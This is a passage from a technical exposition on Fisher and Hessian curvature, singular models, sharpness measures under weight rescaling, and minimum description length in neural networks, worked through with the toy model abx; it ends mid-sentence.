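For softmax and for a bell curve of fixed variance, the first term is the Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs, also known as the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second term, the *residual*, combines the remaining errors with the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. It is zero if the network fits every example exactly. In the population loss, it is also zero when the predicted distribution matches the true one, because the errors then average to zero at every input. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025), which studies networks trained to imitate another network, shows that the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix at the global optimum.

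The Hessian and the Fisher matrix can differ greatly when the model fits the data poorly. For the model abx with x = 1 and y = 2, the Hessian's residual term is −(2 − ab) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Point | Slope ab | Eigenvalues of F | Eigenvalues of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 2 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |

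At a = b = 1, the direction (1, −1) is a null direction of the Fisher matrix, yet the loss curves upwards along it. Moving in this direction lowers the network's slope only at second order, but because the network is still far from fitting the data, the loss also changes at second order. At the origin, the Fisher matrix is zero, but the origin is a saddle point from which the loss falls along (1, 1).

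With many noisy examples, abx can't fit them all, but the Hessian and the Fisher matrix still agree on the hyperbola of minima. The second derivative of each output is proportional to xᵢ, so the Hessian's residual term is proportional to Σ(yᵢ − abxᵢ)xᵢ, which is zero at the best slope. In larger networks, the residual term may not be zero at a minimum.

### Where the rank drops

The rank of F can drop at special parameter settings. For the model abx, the rank is 1 everywhere except at a = b = 0, where it is 0.

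Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, analyse a model from educational testing with the same structure. The chance of a correct answer depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its "discrimination", or how strongly ability affects the answer. Multiplying all the discriminations by a constant and dividing all the abilities and difficulties by it leaves the predictions unchanged, just like rescaling the weights in abx. With 10 questions and 100 respondents, the model has 119 parameters once one ability is fixed at zero. The Fisher matrix has rank 118 if no discrimination is zero and the abilities are not all equal. Setting one question's discrimination to zero makes its difficulty irrelevant, which lowers the rank by one. If all ten discriminations are zero and the abilities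 still differ, the rank falls to 10.

As with the Hessian, the loss can change along a direction with eigenvalue zero. Suppose the true slope in abx is zero and E[x²] = 1. At the origin, the a axis and the diagonal a = b both have eigenvalue zero. Moving any distance along the a axis keeps the slope at zero, so the loss stays constant. Moving a distance t along the diagonal, to a = b = t/√2, raises the slope to t²/2 and the KL divergence from the true distribution to t⁴/8.

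Moving along the hyperbola ab = 2 instead of its tangent avoids this growth. But at the origin, every curve that leaves along the diagonal makes the slope nonzero.

Shirodkar derives a way to use the Fisher matrix at nearby points to find how fast the divergence grows. If the divergence grows as t²ᵏ along a direction, then under some conditions on the other directions, the Fisher value along it grows as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. For an ordinary direction, k = 1 and the Fisher value is positive at t = 0. Along the diagonal a = b of f(x) = abx, k = 2 and the value is t². For f(x) = abcx, moving equally along all three weights from the origin gives k = 3, so the divergence grows as t⁶ and the Fisher value grows as t⁴.

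The second derivative of the divergence t⁴/8 is 1.5t², which exceeds the Fisher value t² by 0.5t². This difference is the residual term, which appears because the model no longer matches the truth away from the origin. Shirodkar's general result is that the coefficient of the Fisher value is 2k² times the coefficient of the divergence. Here k = 2, so the Fisher coefficient is 8 × ⅛ = 1.

In a numerical test on a deep linear network with k = 2, the measured exponent was 1.96 ± 0.07, close to the predicted value of 2. The test used hand-set values of the distance t. Shirodkar warns that on actual training runs, pipelines often use gradients from the observed labels, which shrink with the training error. The results can then fit a power law well but give the wrong exponent.

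### What fails in a singular model

Suzuki and colleagues call a model *regular* if exactly one parameter setting comes closest to the true distribution, that setting lies in the interior of parameter space, and the Fisher matrix there is invertible. Much of classical statistics assumes all three conditions, but the model abx fails the first and third.

In a regular model with n observations, the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true parameters, with covariance F⁻¹/n. If F has a zero eigenvalue, it has no inverse, so this formula cannot be used. Small eigenvalues also make estimation difficult. Sun and Nielsen note that if an eigenvalue is below ε, an unbiased estimate from one observation has a variance of at least 1/ε along the corresponding eigenvector. For ε = 0.0001, reducing the variance to 1 takes about 10,000 observations.

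In the model abx, the estimated slope ab has the usual standard error of 1/√n when the noise and the inputs have variance 1. If the true slope is zero and n is 10,000, the estimate is typically about 0.01 in size, and two weights of equal magnitude that produce it are each about 0.1. The error in the weights shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, while halving the error in the slope takes four times as much.

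Hypothesis tests fail for a similar reason. By Wilks's theorem, when extra parameters are unnecessary, twice the log-likelihood gained by adding them follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. The model abx has two more parameters than the zero function, but they determine only one slope, ab, so the correct distribution has one degree of freedom. Its 5% threshold is 3.84, whereas counting parameters would give 5.99.

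The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) and the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) compare models of different sizes by penalising the number of parameters. For a model with N parameters, they are

AIC = −2 log-likelihood + 2N

BIC = −2 log-likelihood + N log n

where lower scores are better. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data. Its penalty assumes that fitting each parameter improves the training log-likelihood by half a unit on average and worsens the log-likelihood on new data by the same amount. In abx, only the slope can fit noise, so AIC charges for one parameter too many.

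BIC approximates the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. Near the best fit, the likelihood falls off along an eigenvector roughly as exp(−½nκt²), so the region of good fit has a width proportional to 1/√(nκ). The product of N such widths contains the factor n^(−N/2), and minus twice the logarithm of this factor is the penalty N log n. When κ is zero, the region does not narrow at this rate, so the derivation fails.

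The digit classifier has 101,770 parameters, so with 60,000 training images its BIC penalty is about 1.12 million. A model with no parameters that gives each digit a probability of 10% has a total BIC of only about 276,000. Because a lower BIC is better, BIC would rank this blind guessing above a classifier that is always right. It also penalizes abx more than cx, although the two express exactly the same functions.

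Suzuki and colleagues list WAIC, WBIC and sBIC as replacements designed for singular models. The theory behind these criteria rests on the learning coefficient, which equals N/2 in a regular model and is often smaller in a singular one. Using sBIC requires knowing this coefficient, but exact formulas for it exist for only a few kinds of model.

*Natural gradient descent* also requires an inverse. It replaces the gradient ∇L with F⁻¹∇L, so that step size is measured by the change in the predictions rather than the change in the weights. A singular F has no inverse, so people usually either invert only the nonzero eigenvalues, which gives the *pseudo-inverse*, or add a small positive number to every eigenvalue before inverting, which is called *damping*. If F is averaged over the training inputs, the pseudo-inverse discards no part of the training gradient, because that gradient is perpendicular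 to every null direction of F.

In the earlier example with x = 1, y = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step of plain gradient descent raised the slope from 1 to 1.21 when starting from a = b = 1, and to about 1.44 when starting from a = 2, b = ½. With the pseudo-inverse, the steps lead to (1.05, 1.05) and about (2.012, 0.547), and the slope is about 1.10 in both cases. To first order, the two networks now learn at the same speed from the same initial function.

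### Measuring the spectrum of a large network

For a trained network, the full list of eigenvalues, or *spectrum*, is hard to compute. The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has more than 2 × 10¹⁶ entries. But multiplying it by a vector v doesn't require the matrix itself. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use the approximation

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

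which costs two gradient evaluations. The *Lanczos algorithm* starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H again and again, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m steps it produces an m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. Each comes with a weight, which estimates the share of the true eigenvalues that it represents.

The largest eigenvalues emerge first. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps therefore reach one hundredth of it, and 1,200 steps reach less than a millionth. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, so measuring small eigenvalues requires storing all the vectors and correcting them repeatedly. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 GPUs for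 a single checkpoint.

Sagun and colleagues made the first measurements in 2016 and 2017, computing the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks exactly. Around 2019, Papyan, as well as Ghorbani and colleagues, applied the Lanczos method to larger image classifiers and found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers, about as many as there are classes. Karakida and colleagues found that the Fisher matrix also has most eigenvalues close to zero and a few much larger. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports an image classifier with nine outliers, the largest about 62,000 times the size of the bulk eigenvalues.

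Meterez and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million parameters, not counting its input and output embeddings, on 3 billion tokens of web text. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a head and a tail that separated at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The model's vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, and each possible next token is a class, so this matches the earlier finding about classes. The eigenvectors in the head lay mostly in the layer that converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. Those in the tail were spread over all layers, roughly in proportion to each layer's size.

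In the tail, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix followed a power law. The i-th largest was roughly proportional to i^(−0.96), so a tenfold increase in i reduced the eigenvalue about ninefold. The exponent was much the same at every batch size. Each eigenvalue deep in this tail is negligible, but there are so many that each tenfold range of i adds slightly more to their sum than the previous one. The fit covers roughly the 100,000th to the 10 millionth eigenvalue, out of 168 million including the embeddings, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero.

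The Hessian of the same model also had negative eigenvalues, which a Gauss–Newton matrix cannot have, so training had not ended at a minimum of the full loss. Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues in a much larger model, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text, without knowing what data OpenAI had used for training. They used ten Lanczos steps, which is enough to estimate the extremes of the spectrum but gives little information about the region near zero.

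In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) split Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks) and measured the eigenvalues of each component's Fisher matrix at 154 points in training. The inputs were strings of nested brackets, so the results describe sensitivity on that task only. There was no gap between large and small eigenvalues, and so no natural threshold for counting one as large. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 increased the number of large eigenvalues about sixteenfold.

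### Near zero and exactly zero

Finite measurements cannot distinguish a tiny eigenvalue from zero. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore treats any eigenvalue smaller than 0.1% of the largest as noise when it counts negative curvature in the Hessian. This cut-off is relative because multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant.

Proving that an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is exactly zero requires an argument from the architecture. For example, many transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a vector of activations, divides by their spread, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a learned offset. The coordinates sum to zero before scaling, so dividing each output coordinate by its γᵢ gives a vector whose sum is the same for every input. Adding a multiple of (1/γ₁, 1/γ₂, …) to the weights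 of a neuron that receives this output therefore shifts the neuron's input by a constant. Changing the neuron's bias to cancel that constant leaves the network's predictions the same on every input.

*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) tested the underlying prediction on 14 architectures with random initial weights. In all nine that use LayerNorm, the direction in which the activations varied least matched the predicted one to four decimal places. The other five use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, and had no such direction.

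Sun and Nielsen prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters preserves the rank of F, and so the number of zero eigenvalues, but can change how many eigenvalues exceed a threshold ε. In the one-parameter model cx, for example, expressing c in thousandths divides the single eigenvalue by a million without changing the model. Ji and colleagues deal with this by measuring each weight in units of the typical weight in its matrix, which is a reasonable choice of units, though others are possible.

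*Effective dimension* replaces the threshold with a gradual count. Suppose that before seeing any data, one's uncertainty about the position along an eigenvector is a bell curve with variance r². In the quadratic approximation, n examples reduce the variance to r²/(1 + nκr²). The fraction removed is nκr²/(1 + nκr²), which is close to one if the data pin the direction down and zero if they provide no information about it. The effective dimension is the sum over all eigenvectors:

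N_eff = Σᵢ nκᵢr² / (1 + nκᵢr²)

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020), by Maddox and colleagues, traces the idea to Cleveland's 1979 work on splines, and notes that Moody proposed it in the early 1990s as a guide to generalisation and the choice of neural-network architecture. Like the threshold count, this measure generally changes when one reparameterises the network.

Sun and Nielsen use the same eigenvalues to correct the BIC penalty. With a Gaussian prior, each direction adds about ½ log(1 + nκr²) to the description length, whereas BIC adds ½ log n. The table compares the two formulas for four directions with r = 1.

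| Eigenvalue κ | Effective dimension, n = 100 | Effective dimension, n = 10,000 | Cost, n = 100 | Cost, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 4.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.49 | 2.99 | 7.26 | 13.82 |

More data raises the effective dimension towards the rank, 3, but never to the parameter count, 4. The direction with eigenvalue 0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty at first, and adds substantially to it only when there is enough data to determine that direction. The BIC penalty for the four directions would be 9.21 at n = 100 and 18.42 at n = 10,000. Sun and Nielsen offer this as an explanation of why huge networks can have short descriptions, and leave the link from short descriptions to good generalisation to other theories. They also point out that a bell-curve prior counts equivalent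 parameter settings more than once and changes its meaning when the network is reparameterised.

Both formulas have the same limitation as the matrix they use. In the model abx, every eigenvalue is zero at a = b = 0, so the effective dimension and the cost are zero for any amount of data. Yet if the true slope is zero, moving to a = b = 0.5 changes the slope to 0.25 and lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.03 per example. After 1,000 examples, the likelihood at the origin is more than 10¹³ times the likelihood at that point.

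## Measuring flatness, and how rescaling the weights changes the answer

A large network has millions of curvatures at a minimum. To compare the flatness of two minima, researchers reduce each one's curvatures to a single number. Most of these measures can give different values for two networks that make exactly the same predictions.

### Five measures of sharpness

The table defines five common measures at a minimum w. The perturbation δ changes all the weights at once, and κ₁ to κ_N are the curvatures, from largest to smallest.

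| Measure | Definition | Value if the loss is exactly quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | κ₁ |
| Trace | Sum of all the curvatures | κ₁ + … + κ_N |
| Average rise | Mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) for Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation ρ in each weight | ½ρ² × trace |
| Worst rise | Largest L(w + δ) − L(w) for any δ of length ρ or less | ½ρ² × largest eigenvalue |
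| Volume | Size of the connected region around w where the loss stays below L(w) + ε | Proportional to 1/√(κ₁ × … × κ_N), and infinite if any curvature is zero |

The Hessian H of a large network is too big to write out, but the Lanczos algorithm can find its largest eigenvalue. For the trace, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) point to *Hutchinson's method* in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*. This method draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes vᵀHv, and averages the result over several draws. The off-diagonal entries of H cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace.

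For some layers there is an exact formula. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, study convolutional classifiers that average the output of their last convolutional layer over the image just before the softmax. For one image, the trace for that layer's weights is

‖φ‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the average input patch and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. Like the Fisher matrix, this trace shrinks as the network becomes more confident, whether or not it is right.

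Estimating the average rise requires only evaluations of the loss, though a stable estimate may need many noise samples. The worst rise requires a search over all perturbations up to the chosen length. In practice, a few gradient steps find a large rise but not necessarily the largest. Volume is the hardest of the five to compute because it is an integral over all N dimensions. For a large network, it can only be estimated by sampling or approximation.

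The largest eigenvalue and the worst rise depend mainly on the steepest direction, so they can miss differences in the others. The trace is 100 both for a bowl with curvatures 50 and 50 and for one with curvatures 99 and 1, although the region below any given height is about five times as large in the second. Both Hessian measures give the same value for the flat valley ½u² as for the isolated minimum ½u² + v⁴. The average and worst rises do reflect the v⁴ term, but they depend on the chosen ρ, and changing ρ can reverse which of two minima ranks as flatter.

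### One function, any amount of sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They showed that one can change the sharpness of a network without changing its function, and so without changing its test error.

The model f(x) = abx shows how rescaling the weights changes the curvature. For one training example with x = 1 and y = c, the loss is ½(ab − c)². On the hyperbola ab = c, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix and has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. Since (|a| − |b|)² ≥ 0, the non-zero eigenvalue is at least 2|ab| = 2|c|, with equality when |a| = |b|. It has no upper limit, because b = c/a grows without bound as a approaches zero.

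The next table follows the hyperbola for c = 2, with ρ = 0.1. Every row computes the function 2x.

| a | b | Largest eigenvalue, also the trace | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16.25 | 0.081 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 400.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the last row, a perturbation of length 0.1 can set a to zero. The network then outputs zero for every input, and the loss rises to 2.

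Volume also fails as a measure of flatness, but for a different reason. The loss stays below ε wherever ab is within s = √(2ε) of c. For a given positive a, b can lie in a range of width 2s/a, so the part of the region between a = 1 and a = A has area 2s ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. The whole region therefore has infinite area for every non-zero c and every ε, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

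Weighting parameter space by a probability distribution keeps each region's volume finite, because no region can have a probability above one. Rescaling the weights does not change this volume, because the whole hyperbola lies in one region. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) makes a similar point about the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function. Rescaling a trained network leaves this probability unchanged because the function stays the same, but the probability does depend on the distribution used to draw the weights.

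### The argument for ReLU networks

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first-layer weights by α > 0 and dividing the second-layer weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues omit the biases for simplicity, but the argument extends to them. The rescaling divides second derivatives of the loss within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second layer by α², and does not change the mixed derivatives between layers.

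If the Hessian at a minimum is non-zero, it has at least one positive diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, rescaling the network so that this layer shrinks by a factor α < 1 raises the entry to γ/α², which grows without limit as α approaches zero. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it grows too. For any network at such a minimum, there is therefore another that generalises equally well and is as sharp as we choose.

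Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make many directions steep at once, not just one. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen value. Without biases, the digit classifier described earlier has 1,280 weights in its smaller layer. If its Hessian had rank 9,000, rescaling could make at least 7,720 eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

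The worst rise has the problem shown in the last row of the table. Shrinking the first layer until its length is ρ puts a network with constant output within reach of the perturbation. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for ordinary ReLU networks with a variant that restricts the perturbation to a random subspace.

The argument shows that these sharp copies exist, but not that training would ever reach them. Rescaling also cannot make every sharp minimum look flat, even though it can make a flat one look sharp. If T₁ and T₂ are the two layers' contributions to the trace, rescaling changes the total to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which never falls below 2√(T₁T₂).

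### Changing the coordinates

The objection also applies without a symmetry. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and its loss has a minimum with curvature 4 at w = 1 and another with curvature 1 at w = 8. If we describe the same model by q, where w = q³, the minima are at q = 1 and q = 2, and the curvature at each is multiplied by (dw/dq)² = 9q⁴. The curvatures become 36 and 144, so the flatter minimum is now the sharper one, although the model computes the same function at each minimum as before.

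Some common training techniques change coordinates in this way. *Weight normalisation* writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, where the separate number s sets its length. The length of v then has no effect on the function, but multiplying v by a large number makes the loss nearly flat in v, and multiplying it by a small number makes the loss steep. Unlike rescaling two layers, multiplying v by a large enough number can bring the non-zero curvatures for v as close to zero as one likes. The random-subspace variant also fails here.

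Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that the inconsistency comes from forgetting how distance is measured. A *metric* gives the squared length of a small step δ as δᵀGδ, where G is a positive definite matrix. For ordinary distance, G is the identity matrix, which people usually leave out. G must change with the coordinates, and G⁻¹H then has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant in every coordinate system.

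In the example, a metric of 1 for w becomes 9q⁴ for q. Dividing 36 by 9 and 144 by 144 recovers the curvatures 4 and 1. This works for any metric, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix is convenient because standard software for computing derivatives transforms it correctly, while the same software leaves out the identity matrix instead of transforming it.

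The reply answers the objection about coordinates but not the one about rescaling. The points (1, 2) and (4, ½) are different points in the same coordinate system, and with ordinary distance at both, their sharpness is still 5 and 16.25. Treating the move from the first point to the second as a change of coordinates, and transforming the metric accordingly, would give 5 at both. But under the transformed metric at (4, ½), a small step in a has a quarter of its ordinary length and a small step in b has four times its ordinary length. One would not normally use that metric to assess a network found there. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the two problems and leave symmetry to future work. Solving the symmetry problem requires a measure, or a metric, that agrees at all points related by the symmetry.

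### Measures that ignore rescaling

The most direct solution is to choose one representative from each family of rescaled networks. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling can produce. For the network abx, this minimum is 2|c| at every point on the hyperbola.

*Filter normalisation*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 for plotting loss landscapes, adjusts the perturbation instead. A filter is the set of incoming weights of one neuron or convolutional channel. The method draws a random direction and rescales each filter's part of it to the length of that filter's weight vector. In the model abx, each weight is its own filter, so the direction becomes (±a, ±b). A step t along (a, b) changes the slope from c to c(1 + t)², so the curvature in this direction is 4c² at every point on the hyperbola.

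The method handles rescaling a whole layer, but not rescaling a single neuron. Rescaling one neuron changes only one weight in each filter of the next layer, and that weight cannot be identified from the filter's overall length.

*Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, usually measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. It is the largest rise in loss over perturbations δ for which δ₁²/w₁² + … + δ_N²/w_N² is at most ρ². For the model abx, the worst perturbation multiplies both weights by 1 + ρ/√2, which raises the loss by about c²ρ². With c = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the rise is 0.043 in every row of the earlier table.

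Adaptive sharpness doesn't measure curvature along a weight that equals zero, because a relative change leaves that weight at zero. If the best slope is zero, the solution a = 0, b = 3 has a curvature of 9 but an adaptive sharpness of 0. Adding a small constant to the size of each weight avoids this but makes the invariance approximate.

In 2021, Petzka and colleagues proposed *relative flatness*, which they compute for one layer at a time. It is the sum of the inner products of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by the trace of the matching block of the Hessian. For abx, it is a² × b² = c² for both the layer containing a and the layer containing b. Taleghani and colleagues adapt the measure to convolutional layers, where many positions in an image share the same weights.

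### Sharpness in the Fisher metric

Another approach measures distance by how far the predictions move. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, where F is the Fisher matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss. Rescaling a network transforms F and H in the same way, so the trace doesn't change. But the proof assumes that F is invertible, and F is singular in a network with null directions.

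For abx, F and H are the same singular matrix at a perfect fit. The pseudo-inverse gives a sharpness of exactly 1 at every point of every hyperbola. Damping F by adding 1 to its eigenvalues breaks this invariance, giving 0.83 at (1, 2) and 0.94 at (4, ½). In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of both matrices, with a damping of 10⁻⁶. On abx this gives almost exactly 2, the number of parameters, at both points. They acknowledge that their estimator is only approximately invariant.

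The value is constant for any network with Gaussian outputs that fits its training data exactly, not just for the small model. F averaged over those data equals H, so the pseudo-inverse version counts the directions that are not null on the training inputs, regardless of how steep they are.

Ahmed and colleagues also derive a bound on the generalisation gap, with a term inversely proportional to the product of their sharpness measure and the smallest eigenvalue of F. As written, the bound tightens as sharpness increases, which contradicts their conclusion that flatter minima generalise better. The bound is also infinite when F is singular.

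*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) instead removes the symmetries first, by treating all reordered and rescaled copies of a shallow network as one point. The resulting space is called a *quotient*, and its metric comes from the network's outputs. For the model abx, the quotient has one coordinate, the slope ab. The loss ½(ab − c)² has curvature 1 in that coordinate, which agrees with the pseudo-inverse.

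### Symmetries of attention

Correcting for rescaling is not enough for transformers, because the weights in an attention head can be transformed by any invertible matrix without changing the head's output. The model f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x has a similar symmetry, because rotating the vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) by the same angle preserves the slope. If both vectors equal (√2, 0), the slope is 2, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives a second solution in which both equal (1, 1). Adaptive sharpness, which was designed to correct for rescaling, is 4ρ² for the first solution and 2ρ² for the second, to leading order. The ordinary Hessian trace is 4 for both, because rotations preserve Euclidean distance.

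da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspect that such symmetries explain why earlier sharpness measures correlated only weakly with test performance in transformers. In a self-attention layer with four d-by-d matrices and no rotary position embeddings, the symmetries account for 2d² of the 4d² parameter directions. Their alternative, *geodesic sharpness*, works on the quotient and has three ingredients:

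1. A metric that gives corresponding steps the same length at equivalent parameter settings.
2. Perturbations that start perpendicular, in that metric, to the directions of the symmetry.
3. Movement along *geodesics*, the straightest paths that the metric allows, instead of ordinary straight lines.

For abx, a suitable metric is δa²/a² + δb²/b². Its geodesics multiply the weights by exponentials, taking a to aeˢ and b to beᵗ. Steps with s = −t stay on the hyperbola, so the measure uses only steps with s = t. A step of length ρ then has s = t = ρ/√2 and changes the slope from c to c·exp(√2ρ). With c = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.046 from every point on the hyperbola. Replacing eˢ with 1 + s gives the adaptive value of 0.043, and da Silva and colleagues show more generally that adaptive measures result from ignoring the curvature of these paths. When the geodesics have no exact formula,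 they approximate them to second order in the step.

The symmetry rules out some metrics but leaves more than one to choose from. Da Silva and colleagues test two metrics and compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales an optimiser's steps. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines flatness on a quotient, using the Hessian trace, and relates it to the stability of SGD.

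A quotient also has points where it is not smooth. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) obtain a smooth space of functionally distinct transformers, but only at generic parameter settings. In the model abx, the metric above becomes infinite when either weight is zero. When the best slope is zero, the solutions form a cross where a = 0 or b = 0, so the metric excludes all of them, including the origin, where the model is most degenerate.

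### Invariance without prediction

A measure that depends only on the function a network computes must be invariant under symmetries, but invariance doesn't make it informative about test error. The pseudo-inverse Fisher measure equals 1 for every non-zero slope ab in the model abx, and a measure with the same value for every network would also be invariant.

A measure that distinguishes between solutions can still rank the worse one as flatter. The earlier network, f(x) = u₁ReLU(x) + u₂ReLU(x − 1), has only the parameters u₁ and u₂. The settings (2, 0) and (1, 2) both fit its one training example, x = 2 and y = 4, but predict 6 and 7 at x = 3. To leading order, adaptive sharpness is 8ρ² for the first and 4ρ² for the second, so the second is flatter. If the true relationship is y = 2x, the sharper solution is exactly right on all positive inputs and the flatter one is wrong at x = 3. If the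 true value at x = 3 is 7, the flatter solution predicts better there. Any measure computed only from the weights and the training example ranks the two solutions the same way in both cases.

Any link from sharpness to test error therefore has to come from an assumption about the data. Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into one term for how well the training set represents the data distribution and another for how robust the network is to small changes in its internal features. Relative flatness concerns the second term, and it is related to generalisation only under their explicit assumption that the correct labels stay the same when the features change slightly.

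## From flat regions to short descriptions

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle supplies one such assumption about the data, that the patterns that let us describe the training data briefly will also hold for new data. Under MDL, we choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. Flatness matters because a weight in a flat direction can be written with fewer digits.

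### What it costs to send a weight

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. Both know the network's architecture. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the difference between its output and the correct output on each example. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and adds these differences to its outputs to recover the correct outputs.

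An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to encode an event of probability p, so errors to which the model assigns high probability take few bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Encoding the errors on n examples takes nL(w) nats plus a constant that depends on the precision of the outputs, where L is the training loss.

Suppose a weight lies in a range of width R, and the sender rounds it to the nearest point on a grid with spacing Δ. Naming one of the R/Δ points costs log(R/Δ) nats. Rounding shifts the weight by an amount whose mean square is Δ²/12, so if the loss has curvature κ in that direction, the errors cost nκΔ²/24 nats more on average. The sum

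log(R/Δ) + nκΔ²/24

is smallest at Δ = √(12/(nκ)). With n = 10,000 and R = 10, a weight with curvature 1 needs a spacing of 0.035 and costs 8.2 bits. With curvature 0.01, the spacing is 0.35 and the cost is 4.9 bits.

The width of a minimum at a fixed height is proportional to 1/√κ. Doubling the width in one direction therefore doubles the best spacing, halves the number of grid points and saves one bit.

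The savings have to be large before a network is worth sending. Sending 60,000 digit labels without a network takes 60,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 199,000 bits. The digit classifier has 101,770 parameters, so it shortens the message only if it needs fewer than two bits per parameter on average.

Hinton and van Camp replaced the grid with noise. The sender describes each weight by a bell curve Q with mean μ and standard deviation s, and both sides agree beforehand on a bell curve P with mean zero and standard deviation r. The cost of the weight is then the KL divergence

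KL(Q‖P) = log(r/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2r²) − ½

This follows from the *bits-back* argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to Wallace in 1990. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise weight from Q, and sends that weight to many digits using a code based on P. After decoding the whole message, the receiver can rerun the training algorithm, reconstruct Q and work out which random bits picked the weight. The sender could have used those bits to carry another message, so they are subtracted from the message length. Extra digits increase the message length and the number of recovered bits equally, so they don't change the net length.

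As long as s is much smaller than r, doubling s saves about one bit, as with the grid. A weight with μ = 0 and s = r needs no bits to describe.

Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a network with 521 weights, trained on 105 examples to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Always guessing the mean would give a relative squared error of 1. The network's error was 0.967 with no penalty on its weights, 0.317 with a carefully tuned penalty on their squares, and 0.286 with the new method. But the solution with the shortest total description was a network that always guessed the mean. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of coding weights. They found the better network only by gradually phasing in the penalty on the weights' description length.

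### Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted a method that did not depend on choosing a good P in advance. They looked for a large box in parameter space, centred on the trained weights, inside which the training error stays below a tolerance. If the box extends a distance Δwᵢ on either side of weight i, the weights cost

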